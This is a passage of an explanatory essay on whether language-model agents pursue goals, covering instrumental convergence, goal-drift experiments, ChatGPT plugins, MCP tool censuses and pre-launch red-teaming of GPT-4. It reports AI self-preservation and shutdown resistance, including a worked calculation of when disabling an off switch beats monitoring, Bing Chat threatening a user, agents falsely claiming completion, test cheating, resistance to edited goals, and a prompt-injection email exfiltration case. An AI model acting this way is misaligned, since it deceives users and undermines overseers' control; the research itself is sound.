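The formal method in the second row is the decision transformer. Researchers train a model on records of actions and the scores those actions earned. They then ask it to predict which actions go with a high score, which amounts to predicting how to succeed.

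Christiano considers imitation fairly safe as long as the model imitates someone with good intentions. He also points out that imitation does not produce actions much cleverer than that person's.

A model might also acquire goals just by learning to predict text. Its capacity is limited, so it has to choose what to work out and what to keep for later. It may predict better if it makes these choices by estimating their results. Training would then favour models that do so, and a model that weighs results in one area might begin to do so in others. Christiano had seen no worrying example when he wrote, and thought this route much more speculative than reward training or a search scaffold. But it would be the worst of the three if it happened, because a model could predict well only because doing so served some other goal, and it would then pass its tests for the same reason. Claude 3.5 Haiku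 chooses rhymes in advance, which shows that a model can look ahead in order to write, but not that it has any aim beyond the poem.

Most current agents use a simpler loop than the one in the last row. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how common agent systems split a goal into smaller ones and check whether they have met the original goal before declaring the work finished. In 2026, the person who had asked the question wrote that it now seemed obvious how to turn language models into agents.

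The list gives the original claim some support, at least for base models. Of the routes listed, only reward training and the speculative route through prediction would leave a new goal in the model's weights.

### Why different goals favour the same means

A system is usually more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is, if nobody switches it off or changes the goal, and if it has more money and computers. A system that is good at planning would therefore tend to seek these things without being asked. This argument is called instrumental convergence, because systems with very different goals would seek the same means of achieving them. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro put it forward in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine that has to fetch the coffee, which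 it can't do if it has been switched off.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the force of the argument and one of its limits. Suppose a machine would complete its job 80% of the time if nobody interfered, but there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off first. Its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. If it could disable the switch without risk, that would rise to 80%. But if there is a 15% chance that someone catches it trying and shuts it down, its chance of success is 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%, so it does better to leave the switch alone. Good monitoring can therefore make resistance a bad plan, at least until the machine becomes good at avoiding the monitors.

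The argument also assumes that the machine's only goal is to get the coffee. If its goal includes obeying the person at the switch, the conclusion no longer follows. Russell and his collaborators showed that a machine will accept being switched off if it is unsure what people want and believes they know best.

Not all of these means depend on a goal that lasts beyond one task.

| Means | Reason within a single task | Reason that depends on a lasting goal |
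|---|---|---|
| Staying switched on | The coffee has not arrived | There will be more to do afterwards |
| Getting money, computers or access | They help with the present job | They may help with jobs that nobody has set yet |
| Preventing changes to the goal | Someone might change it before the job is done | Someone might retrain the model next month |
| Behaving well in tests in order to act differently later | Almost none | The opportunity comes after the test |

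An agent with one narrow job can have a reason to resist shutdown or break into a computer. The OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were working on test problems. A lasting goal matters most for patient strategies, such as building up resources for an unknown future use or deceiving the people who test the system. Those strategies are central to the fear of a takeover because they would leave people little warning.

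A single task may also be very long. Keeping a company profitable, for example, is a job with no end, and a sentence in a file is enough to assign it to an agent. So the argument requires only that something keeps bringing the system back to a lasting goal, whether or not that goal came from training.

Evidence that language models try to preserve themselves is harder to interpret, because the test scenario may encourage the behaviour. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier observations as isolated and often qualitative, and proposes looking instead for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions.

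### Whether long tasks require wanting

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that the ability to complete long tasks is correlated with wanting things. When he wrote, AI systems were weak at long tasks and did not seem to want much, and he argued that these were more or less the same fact. Long plans keep running into obstacles in the real world, and a system that turns to something else at each one will rarely finish. A system that does finish must keep finding ways back to its target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and claims nothing about feelings. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples.

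Soares adds that the system may want something other than what its developers trained it for. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans came to want good food, warmth and friends, and later invented contraception. If a system with the wrong target is very good at getting past obstacles, a person who tries to shut it down is another obstacle. Soares admits that he argues even less for this mismatch than for the claim that the system would want things at all.

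Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue against treating language-model agents as ordinary agents with stable goals. They think we can attribute goals to something only if we can tell it apart from its surroundings and recognize it as the same thing later. They give four reasons why this is hard to do with language-model agents: the model retains nothing between calls, its output is partly random, small changes in wording can change what it does, and it interacts with the world only through text, which may be incomplete or misleading.

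Perrier and Bennett argue that memory and tools don't solve the problem. A memory file is just more text in the input, and the next output may contradict it. Tools leave a record of what the agent did, but the model may use them differently next time. If two agents share one model and part of a memory, it isn't clear whether they are two agents at all. Perrier and Bennett answer the objection that people are inconsistent too by arguing that a person remains the same however somebody describes them, and that the law gives a company its continuity.

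The example of the company seems to count against Perrier and Bennett. A company's aims can survive in contracts and minutes even after all its staff have left. Similarly, a scaffold can keep a goal in a file, even if the model that reads the file retains nothing between calls. A goal can therefore persist without a single persistent agent to hold it. Perrier and Bennett could answer that each new reading may distort the goal. That is a fair worry, but they acknowledge that how much their four problems matter in practice is largely an empirical question.

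Soares's argument also has a gap. If a system keeps returning to its target for sixteen hours, it wants something, in his sense, for those sixteen hours, but it doesn't necessarily want anything the next morning. Some of the persistence may also come from a scaffold that repeats the goal at every step, which is software an operator can stop or edit. His argument does establish that nobody should expect a system that is excellent at long projects to be easily deterred.

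### How hard a model tries

Measuring whether a system pursues a goal is difficult because it may fail from lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from ability with the formula

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score if it used its full ability − random score)

If a model would build a 15 cm tower by choosing at random and an 18 cm tower by using its full ability, the difference is 3 cm. If it builds a 17 cm tower, it achieves 2 of those 3 cm, so its goal-directedness is 2/3. A weak model can get the maximum score of 1 by using its full ability.

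In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. The researchers separately tested how well it could estimate the height of one block, and used the result to calculate how tall a tower it should have managed. Most of the eight models tested, which came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of that height. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once.

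The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that effort is a fairly stable trait. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. In another task, the researchers randomly changed a fifth of the model's actions and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still used nearly all of their ability, recovering from obstacles in the way Soares describes. All eight models are now old, and the tests cover only goals given in the prompt. A model might also put little effort into stacking blocks because training taught it to give short answers.

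### Goal drift

An agent shows goal drift when it gradually moves away from its original goal. Arike and colleagues measured this by having a model manage a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, they told the model either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions. They then gave it emails and news stories that pushed it towards the other goal but contained no order to switch. The drift score is the drop in the share of the budget that the model invests in stocks that suit its assigned goal. If this pressure reduces the share from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

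After 30 rounds, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit and the prompt simply stated it, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when their goal was low emissions. Adding that the assigned goal was the model's "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

A harder test, closer to instrumental convergence, required the model to pursue profit first as a means and then return to reducing emissions. The longer it had pursued profit, the more it drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens. Models failed to sell the old stocks more often than they bought new ones of the wrong kind. They seem to drift because they imitate the earlier rounds in the transcript, not because they are far from the original instruction, but Arike and colleagues call the evidence for this only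 suggestive.

Newer models resist pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test in *Inherited Goal Drift* with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds in any of the newer ones. But when a newer model took over the fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, it often continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across these experiments.

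In another experiment, which matters more for control, the researchers let a model pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote its system prompt to tell it to reduce emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude that reasons in writing before it acts usually switched. The researchers didn't announce the change in the conversation, so the models may have missed it. Even so, an operator who edits an agent's goal and assumes the agent has adopted the new one could be badly mistaken. A transcript full of profitable trades may be enough to explain why the models persisted, without any deep attachment to profit.

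Menon and colleagues point out that drift and resistance to drift both carry risks. An agent that drifts easily is open to pressure from others, including attackers, while one that never drifts may be harder to correct and could pursue a harmful goal for longer. Low drift therefore reduces the risk of accidents, but not necessarily the risk of losing control of the agent.

In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents build 3D games from scratch, which typically took about two and a half to eight hours. The best of the four systems scored only 64.7 out of 100 on whether its games worked as specified, but the agents' logs showed that they rarely lost track of the goal. This is evidence against Perrier and Bennett's expectation that unstable goals would be a major obstacle, at least for a single long job with a clear specification.

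In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to keep working until they had produced a certain number of valid items. Agents submitted duplicates or stopped early and claimed to have finished. On one type of task, agents with the usual scaffolds never succeeded, but agents with a scaffold that kept a list of the remaining work succeeded 25–50% of the time. Much of an agent's persistence may therefore come from simply keeping track of what is left to do.

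These numbers are hard to compare because researchers have no agreed standard for goal drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) explains that an agent that changes its priorities after new intelligence arrives is adapting properly, while one that has misread its orders is drifting. According to the paper, telling the two apart is still an open problem. None of the experiments looked for goals a model had learned in training, which are the goals that most concern Soares.

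### Goals that people can read

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents with written goals make a loss-of-control catastrophe much less likely. They compare these agents with older programs that learned everything from rewards, and describe three problems that written goals should ease.

Rewards often specify the wrong thing. Researchers once tried to train a program to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to turn the red brick upside down. With an agent built on a language model, you can instead write "put the red brick on the blue one", and the model can interpret that instruction correctly.

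Programs trained on rewards also confuse means with ends. One that had to open chests with keys went on collecting keys when it had more than it could use. A language model can understand that a key is only useful for opening a chest. (GPT-OSS-20B's interest in a key without a door suggests that this understanding is not always reliable.)

It is hard to tell what goals a trained network has. But when an agent writes down its beliefs, goals and plans, people can check them and stop the agent if the plan looks dangerous.

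They quantify this using Carlsmith's estimates, which multiply four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on advanced AI existing and the earlier steps having occurred.

| Step | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet conditions that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
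| They gain enough power to disempower humanity permanently | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The reductions are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of these probabilities. Most of the difference between 10% and 0.05% comes from dividing the probabilities of two steps by ten.

The written goal may not be the only one. If developers train the model on rewards, mistakes in those rewards can affect the part of the system that reads the file and writes the plans. Christiano describes this route, and it is one way the mismatch Soares expects could arise. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests shows that a clear task description is not enough to keep a model to the intended task, though it doesn't prove that the model has a lasting goal of getting high scores.

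Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered whether a future model might secretly promote its own goals while planning a Valentine's Day party. They thought this unlikely because the model would not know that its answers were controlling an agent. They also argued that, since the model's weights don't change while the agent runs, it could pursue a long plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

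The point about ignorance is much weaker now, because developers build agents that tell the model what it is doing. In Arike and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the model had a job at an investment fund and a set of trading tools. The point about notes still holds in part, but a model with a goal in its weights needs notes only to track its progress, and what a model writes may leave out what influenced it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite an experiment in which two earlier models gave reasons for an answer without mentioning the hint that had biased them, though they couldn't reproduce this with GPT-4.

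Readable goals may still be worth having. Suppose that reward training cancels all their benefit for the first two steps in the table, but checking written plans still halves the chance of the third. The total is then 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.2 × 0.95, or about 5%, half of Carlsmith's figure. This reduction is much smaller than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hoped for, and it depends on the written plans being accurate enough for checks to work. They recommend agents of this kind only as the safest way to build agents, and accept that it may be safer to build none. But they warn that goal-directed behaviour might emerge unexpectedly in systems built only to answer questions.

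## How plugins turn text into actions

A language model's only output is text, whatever it plans or pursues. OpenAI made this point in *ChatGPT plugins*, its March 2023 launch post. The text can contain useful instructions, OpenAI wrote, "but to actually follow these instructions you need another process". Plugins connected ChatGPT to such processes. The first came from companies such as Expedia, Instacart and OpenTable, and OpenAI expected people to use plugins for tasks like booking flights and ordering food.

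### One request, step by step

OpenAI's example is an app that keeps a to-do list. The manifest described below comes from OpenAI's launch post, but the user's request, the model's call and the app's answer are invented.

1. The app's developer writes a manifest, a short file describing the plugin. OpenAI's example has one description for people ("Manages your TODOs!") and another for the model ("An app for managing a user's TODOs"). It also gives the address of a specification, a second file that lists the operations the app accepts and the data each one needs.
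2. The user switches the plugin on at the start of a conversation. ChatGPT's software then adds a description of the plugin to the model's input.
3. The user types "Add milk to my to-do list". The model calculates the probability of each possible next token, as it always does. Because the input now describes a to-do app, a likely continuation is a request to that app, consisting of the name "todo_manager", the operation "add" and the text "milk".
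4. Ordinary software recognizes the format of a request and sends it over the internet to the app, which adds the item to the user's list.
5. The app sends back a short result, such as "item 12 added", and the software adds this to the model's input.
6. The model continues the text with a reply to the user, such as "I've put milk on your list."

The list changes in step 4, and the language model does nothing in that step. The user never sees the plugin description that prompts the request. According to OpenAI's documentation, which a developer quoted in the forum post *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, the software inserts the description in a hidden message, and the model "may choose" to call the plugin if it seems relevant.

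The programmer Simon Willison published a real example the day after the launch, in *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data* (Willison, 2023). He connected ChatGPT to Datasette, his program for putting databases online, and asked which of Datasette's own add-ons were the most popular. ChatGPT wrote a database query for the five add-ons with the most stars from users. Datasette ran the query and returned five names with their star counts, which ChatGPT turned into a readable answer.

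Willison instructed the model with a paragraph of English that repeatedly warned it against a type of command it kept trying to use. He also found that ChatGPT sometimes made up an answer even after looking up the right data. He suspected that the software was cutting long results short and the model was inventing the missing part.

### The same text with and without a program

Suppose the model writes the same request, to add milk through "todo_manager", in two conversations. In one, no program is attached, and the request appears on the screen as an odd line of text. In the other, the software sends it to the app.

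| | No program attached | To-do plugin attached |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The user wants milk on the list | The user wants milk on the list |
| Knowledge | The model knows what a to-do list is | The same, plus the developer's description of the app |
| Plan | The model writes a one-step plan | The model writes the same one-step plan |
| Action | None, unless the user adds the item | ChatGPT's software sends the request and the app carries it out |
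| Result | A line of text on the screen | A new item on the list |

The model's output is identical in both columns, so the difference in the result comes from the rest of the system. This supports the doubters' point that a model without a program attached cannot change the list, but attaching one takes little work. Willison did it within a day with a short description and a specification, and ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the specification.

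A reply that reports an action is not evidence that the action took place. A model with no plugin could also write "I've put milk on your list" without changing the list. This matters more when the action is a payment. OpenAI's 2026 help page *Plugins in ChatGPT* warns users of a plugin for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, that a reply in the chat does not confirm that a trade went through. Disconnecting the plugin also doesn't cancel a trade it has already submitted. Once the software has sent a request, closing the conversation may no longer stop the action.

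### Why companies train models to call tools

A base model trained on enough software documentation might write a well-formed request without special training in tool use. It might also just write more documentation, or answer from memory and get the answer wrong. To use tools well, a model has to recognize that a tool would help, choose the right one and write the request precisely enough for a program to run it. Companies therefore train models to do this.

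Stephen Wolfram's company built one of the first plugins. It sends questions to Wolfram|Alpha, a service that computes answers from data and formulas, or runs code in the company's programming language. Wolfram (2023), in *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!*, writes that the final part of ChatGPT's training taught it how to hold a conversation and when to consult a person or a plugin, including his company's. He doesn't say what the training consisted of.

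The training was far from complete. Given a string of letters, ChatGPT guessed that it was a DNA sequence but didn't use the plugin until Wolfram typed "Use Wolfram". His company instructed the model in capital letters never to write variable names in a certain style, but it sometimes did. ChatGPT used Wolfram|Alpha more easily than the programming language, because Wolfram|Alpha accepts loosely worded English while code has to be exactly right.

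Attaching a plugin to a text predictor leaves its weights unchanged, but training it to use plugins changes them. The trained model has learned to write requests as well as replies, even if no tool is attached to carry them out. The skill also seems to transfer to new tools. OpenAI almost certainly did not train ChatGPT on Willison's plugin, which did not exist until the launch, but the model could use it from the description. ChatGPT's existing knowledge of the query language helped.

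### Responding to results

ChatGPT often called the plugin more than once to answer a question, sometimes several times. When Wolfram asked it to compare the temperatures in Timbuktu and New York, it called the plugin once for each city. When he asked how big Mercury is, it first got data on the wrong Mercury and had to call the plugin again. If its code produced errors, it could rewrite the code and run it again.

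When a model calls plugins in a loop, the software adds each result to the input before the model writes its next request, so that request can depend on what happened. A single answer can't adapt in this way, because the model finishes writing it before anyone tries it out. At best, the answer can include instructions for what to do if something fails.

The retry loop helps only if the model can detect that something went wrong. Faulty code often produces an error message, which the model receives only if it has a tool to run the code. But a query about the wrong meaning of "Mercury" returns valid data and no error message, so the model has to detect the mistake from the data itself.

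The loop also makes the system goal-directed in a modest sense, because the system works towards an answer and adjusts when it runs into an obstacle. The user supplies the goal, and in these examples the system stops pursuing it once it has replied.

### From WebGPT to the Model Context Protocol

Language models were using tools before plugins existed. OpenAI's launch post listed several forerunners, including its own WebGPT and Google's LaMDA, which could read information from the internet and so go beyond their training data. Willison points to ReAct, a method from a research paper, which he had already tried out in a short program. The program offers the model several tools, runs the ones named in the model's output and feeds the results back. Developers who could call a language model from their own software could therefore already build such a loop, and plugins made it available to people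 who don't write programs.

In June 2023, OpenAI added function calling to the service that developers use to access its models. It uses the same mechanism as plugins, but without ChatGPT's interface. A developer describes some functions in their own program, and the model can reply with the name of a function and the values to pass to it. The developer's code then controls whether the function runs.

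ChatGPT plugins did not catch on. In June 2023, Willison wrote in *4 posts tagged “chatgpt-plugins”* that Altman had reportedly said they did not yet have product-market fit, meaning that too few people found them worth using. Willison used OpenAI's own web browser and code plugins every day, but he didn't use any from other companies. He quoted another writer's explanation that people who know what they want can often get it faster with a few clicks on a website. OpenAI later discontinued plugins and offered custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up for a particular purpose.

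OpenAI had predicted at the launch that open standards would emerge for connecting AI systems to other software. The one that became dominant was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which a competitor, Anthropic, introduced in November 2024 for any company to use. *Seismology modeling agent* (2025), a paper about an assistant for geophysicists, describes how MCP works. When the model outputs a request for a tool, a program called a client finds and calls an MCP server, which is a small program that offers one or more tools, such as access to a calendar or a web browser.

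A shared standard greatly reduces the number of connections developers have to write. If 10 AI products each needed a separate connection to each of 1,000 services, that would be 10,000 connections. With a shared standard, each product and each service needs only one, for a total of 1,010. A service connected for one AI product is then available to the others too.

By 2026, OpenAI was using the name "plugins" again. According to OpenAI's *Plugins*, an index for developers, the new plugins consist of MCP servers, which use a competitor's standard, "skills" (written instructions for a type of task) and optional screens for the user. OpenAI is now phasing out custom GPTs, and some business customers have been unable to create new ones since 26 October 2026.

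The new plugins also require less from the user. In 2023, OpenAI described plugins as acting on a user's explicit request. ChatGPT can now carry out a task every hour, or whenever somebody changes a document or replies in a discussion. The user may have typed the instruction weeks earlier and may not be watching when the software acts on it.

As in the to-do example, the model still chooses tools by reading descriptions that their developers wrote. A developer can therefore use a description to advertise to the model. OpenAI now forbids descriptions meant to make the model prefer one plugin's tools to another's, and tells developers to avoid words such as "best" and "official".

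### Tools that read and tools that act

Some tools only let a model look things up. OpenAI's first browser plugin could make only GET requests, which retrieve web pages, so it could not submit a form. OpenAI's code plugin ran programs in a closed environment without internet access. Plugins from other companies could also make POST requests, which send data for a website to store or act on, and OpenAI required their developers to get the user's confirmation first. People disagreed from the start about whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

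Reading and acting are hard to separate, because a request to load a web page can also send information. In May 2023, Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT plugins using a web page with hidden instructions. As Willison describes it, ChatGPT loaded the page, fetched the user's latest email and then loaded another web address with a summary of the email added to the end. Each step looks like reading, but the last one sent the summary to whoever ran that address. OpenAI had said when it launched plugins that allowing only GET requests would reduce some risks without eliminating them.

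Still, it matters whether people mostly connect models to tools that read or to tools that act. The best evidence comes from *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a census by Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. Stein searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidate servers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked whether each was a real server with clearly described tools, which left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools.

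The same model then sorted the tools into three groups. People with degrees in machine learning labelled samples for comparison and agreed with the model 81% of the time. To estimate use, Stein counted monthly downloads from the two main sites that distribute such programs.

| Type of tool | What it does | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Finds and reads data | Searching for event tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
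| Reasoning | Analyses data or ideas | Working through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Changes something outside the system | Sending cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, they rose from 21% to 71%. Use of reading tools must also have grown a lot, since total monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

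Most of the shift comes from tools that control a web browser or a whole computer, which makes the 65% harder to interpret. Unlike a tool for sending cryptocurrency, which has one obvious use, a browser tool can buy something or just look up a train time. The census presumably counts it as an action tool in both cases.

### What the census can and can't measure

Downloads are a rough measure of use. The census records when someone installs a server, but not whether an agent ever calls its tools. It also treats one installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has eight tools that act and two that read, and 100 people install it, the census counts 800 uses of action tools and 200 of reading tools, even if all 100 people use only the reading tools.

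Stein could match only about a fifth of the servers to download figures. The figures leave out servers that run remotely and connections built into chatbots, so they mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Servers for software development and other computing work made up about 90% of the downloads.

Another limitation probably makes the rise look smaller than it was. For servers created before October 2025, Stein used the tools listed on the first of that month. If a server began with tools for reading and added tools for acting later, the census counts the later tools as if they had been there from the start, which would make the 27% too high.

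*How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's own blog post about the census, gives a different starting figure of 24% in a caption. Neither document explains the difference. The blog post may rely on an earlier version of the data, because its count of servers that can make payments stops a month earlier than the paper's. The paper's figure of 27% is safer to use because it appears in the summary, results and conclusion. The choice makes little difference, since the rise is 38 percentage points by the paper's figures and 41 by the blog post's.

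Counting calls would be a better way to measure how often agents act, but companies rarely publish such counts. The software company Atlassian reports that nearly a third of the calls to its MCP tools write data, which implies that the rest mostly read it. This is one company's account of its own product, and Atlassian was impressed that the share was so high. Still, the figure suggests that agents may read more often than they act, even when most of the tools people install can act.

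Stein rated the stakes of tools by how much decisions in the matching occupations usually affect other people. Most action tools so far have had moderate stakes, such as those for managing computer systems. Finance was the main exception, with more action tools than would be expected for such a high-stakes field. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

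AI systems are also helping to build the tools. In January 2025, 6% of new servers showed signs that an AI coding program had helped to write them, and by February 2026 the share was 62%. The true share is probably higher, because these figures count only cases where the program left a visible trace. Engineers can now get a language model to do much of the work that the doubters say is needed before a text predictor can act. Stein warns that counting public tools will stop being useful if agents start to build their own as needed.

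## How plugins change the assessment of danger

Suppose a company attaches an email plugin to a model without changing its weights. The model's ability to answer chemistry questions and plan ahead stays the same, but its messages can now reach people without anyone copying them out, and messages from strangers now enter its input. Because the plugin returns results, the system can also try again when an attempt fails.

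*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts language-model agents with brains, which are built to control a body, with prediction as a by-product. Engineers optimize a language model to predict text first and adapt it for control afterwards. The paper describes the connection between the model and the surrounding software as a bottleneck, but also as an aid to governance, because every action has to pass through it and an operator can put a check there.

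Anyone assessing a plugin has to decide whether it creates a danger, increases an existing one, or reveals what the model could already do. People were arguing about this within a day of the launch of ChatGPT plugins.

### What developers could already do

Sceptics argued that any danger from connecting a model to other systems existed before OpenAI announced plugins on 23 March 2023. OpenAI already let developers call its models from their own programs, so a developer could connect one to an email account, a shop or a loop that ran for days.

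Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes reviews of AI news, accepted most of this but suggested four ways plugins could create new risk. They made it easier for ordinary users to act on a model's output, and made them more willing to trust it. They made connections easier and more rewarding to build, so companies would build more of them. Everyone might get into bad habits, such as giving an AI product all their data and permissions. And OpenAI could train the model to use plugins, which users can't do themselves.

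Mowshowitz at first assumed that OpenAI was only giving the model instructions in its prompt. He corrected his post after a reader pointed out that OpenAI had described an experimental model that knew when and how to use plugins. He still doubted that the change was fundamental compared with what a determined developer could build, but he expected the practical effect to be huge. Another reader thought OpenAI's approval mattered in itself, because people who have to build a connection themselves have time to wonder whether it is wise, while a button in ChatGPT suggests that an expert has already checked.

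Ease of use matters even if the technology is old. Suppose, for illustration, that one session in 10,000 goes badly wrong. If 1,000 developers each run ten sessions a day, about one session a day will go badly wrong. If a million ordinary users each run one session a day, about 100 will, and those users are less likely to notice.

Later events support Mowshowitz more than the sceptics, though not about the 2023 plugins themselves. Few people found those plugins worth using, so their direct effect was probably small. The large increase in connections came with MCP. Mowshowitz's worry about habits also looks reasonable. Willison notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now defaults to "auto mode" for most paying users, which means it asks for permission less often.

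One argument for launching early was that it is better for weak models to fail in public while the stakes are low, because people will learn from the failures. Someone else replied that, after a few years of privacy breaches and petty vandalism, the public might instead conclude that AI causes nothing worse. Both were guesses, but in security, at least, early exposure did lead to useful research, some of it on prompt injection.

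### The launch limits and the Zapier plugin

Before the launch, OpenAI had its own staff and outside experts look for ways to make plugins cause harm, a practice called red-teaming. OpenAI reported that these testers found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received. The company also warned that plugins might increase the harm from "mistaken or misaligned actions" by the model.

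OpenAI limited each of its own tools according to what the tool did. The browser could only retrieve pages, ran on a service separate from the rest of OpenAI's computers, and showed users which sites it had visited. OpenAI also capped the code tool's computing resources. A third tool searched a person's or company's own documents. It had no effects outside the chat, so OpenAI thought its main risk was to privacy. The company first gave access to a small number of users and developers. Its control over unannounced plugins was less careful. Mowshowitz reported that people had found more than 80 of them and could use them, because the only check ran on the user's own computer.

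The day after the launch, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad (2023), complained that OpenAI was being inconsistent. It had cut off its code tool from the internet so that code written by the model would have no direct effects on the world. But it had also given ChatGPT over 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps through a partnership with Zapier, a service that links other companies' apps.

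This isn't quite a contradiction, because a program can do anything its computer allows, whereas a Zapier action is a preset operation, such as adding a row to a spreadsheet. OpenAI also required outside plugins to get the user's confirmation before sending data. Still, someone who replied to davidad estimated a 40% chance that people would find a way to run code through Zapier within a couple of weeks.

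Davidad's complaint is right about the system as a whole. A limit on one tool does not limit the other tools that the same model can call. The code tool could not send an email, but the model could read the code's output and put it in a request to a different plugin. Testing each plugin separately would miss this, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The 12 outside companies in the first batch allow 220 sets of three plugins, and 80 plugins would allow 82,160.

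### A system without goals

One person answered davidad with a version of the doubters' argument, writing that the model was not an agent and had no goals. This person said that giving it control over things in the real world could be dangerous, as using a self-driving car can be, but that "those dangers do not include taking over the world" and never would with this type of model.

A car can kill somebody by accident, so this reply means dropping the two stronger claims and keeping only the one about loss of control. The comparison works well for accidents but less well for the range of things each can affect. A car's controls only move the car, while a language model with a service like Zapier can affect whatever its user has connected.

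Another person objected that a model without goals can still simulate characters who have them. They gave the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot built on GPT-4, which had threatened to expose a user's personal information and ruin his chances of getting a job or a degree. Bing Chat couldn't carry out the threat because it could only write text. If software had connected it to a service for publishing messages, it could have continued the same story by writing a request to carry out the threat.

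But the example does not show that a takeover was likely. A character's goal disappears when the conversation ends, and an angry message is far from the long, careful effort that a takeover would require. The person who denied any risk of takeover was probably right about the models of March 2023, but "never" was much harder to justify because it depends on what counts as the same type of model. Today's models also produce one token at a time, but developers have trained many of them with rewards for completing long tasks.

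### GPT-4 with a chemist's tools

OpenAI had evidence from a test of GPT-4 with tools before it launched plugins. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's report on the model's risks, describes how one of the company's outside experts connected an early version of GPT-4 to tools that searched scientific papers and the web, looked up molecules, proposed modified versions of a compound and checked whether a commercial catalogue sold it.

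The expert chose a harmless starting point, a leukaemia drug, and asked for a similar compound that was unpatented and available to buy. The prompt also set out the order of the steps. The model called the tools one after another. When it gave one tool a compound's name instead of the chemical notation the tool needed, it got an error message, looked up the notation and continued. It found alternatives that were for sale.

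A person still did the most important part, which was the purchase. The prompt described one tool as placing orders, but according to OpenAI's list, the tool only checked the catalogue. When the expert tried to buy one of the compounds, the supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the expert's home. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the supplier knew that the expert worked at a university or had made a mistake.

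The company warned that the same method could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. That is plausible, but the test doesn't measure how much the tools would help a criminal, because an expert chose and connected them and could recognize a sensible answer. The test is better evidence that GPT-4 could coordinate several specialist programs without being trained for that particular job.

In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to web search, equipment manuals and laboratory robots. Their system, Coscientist, designed and ran some standard reactions, although people moved the sample plates by hand. ChemCrow, which another group announced the same year, connected GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools, including checks for dangerous chemicals. It used a robotic laboratory to make an insect repellent and several catalysts.

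Language models have helped novices much more with plans than with laboratory work. A robotic laboratory could do some of the manual work, so connecting one to a model might remove an obstacle that better written instructions cannot. But both groups were experts working with known chemistry, and a company that runs such a laboratory can refuse an order, as a chemical supplier can.

### GPT-4 hires a worker

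OpenAI also asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, to find out whether GPT-4 could survive and spread without help. ARC put early versions of the model in a loop that let them run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of themselves. It then examined whether this program, if it were running on a rented computer with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop.

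According to OpenAI, the versions of the model that ARC tested were ineffective at copying themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. But ARC could not train the model further for these tasks and never tested the final version, which could read longer texts and was better at solving problems.

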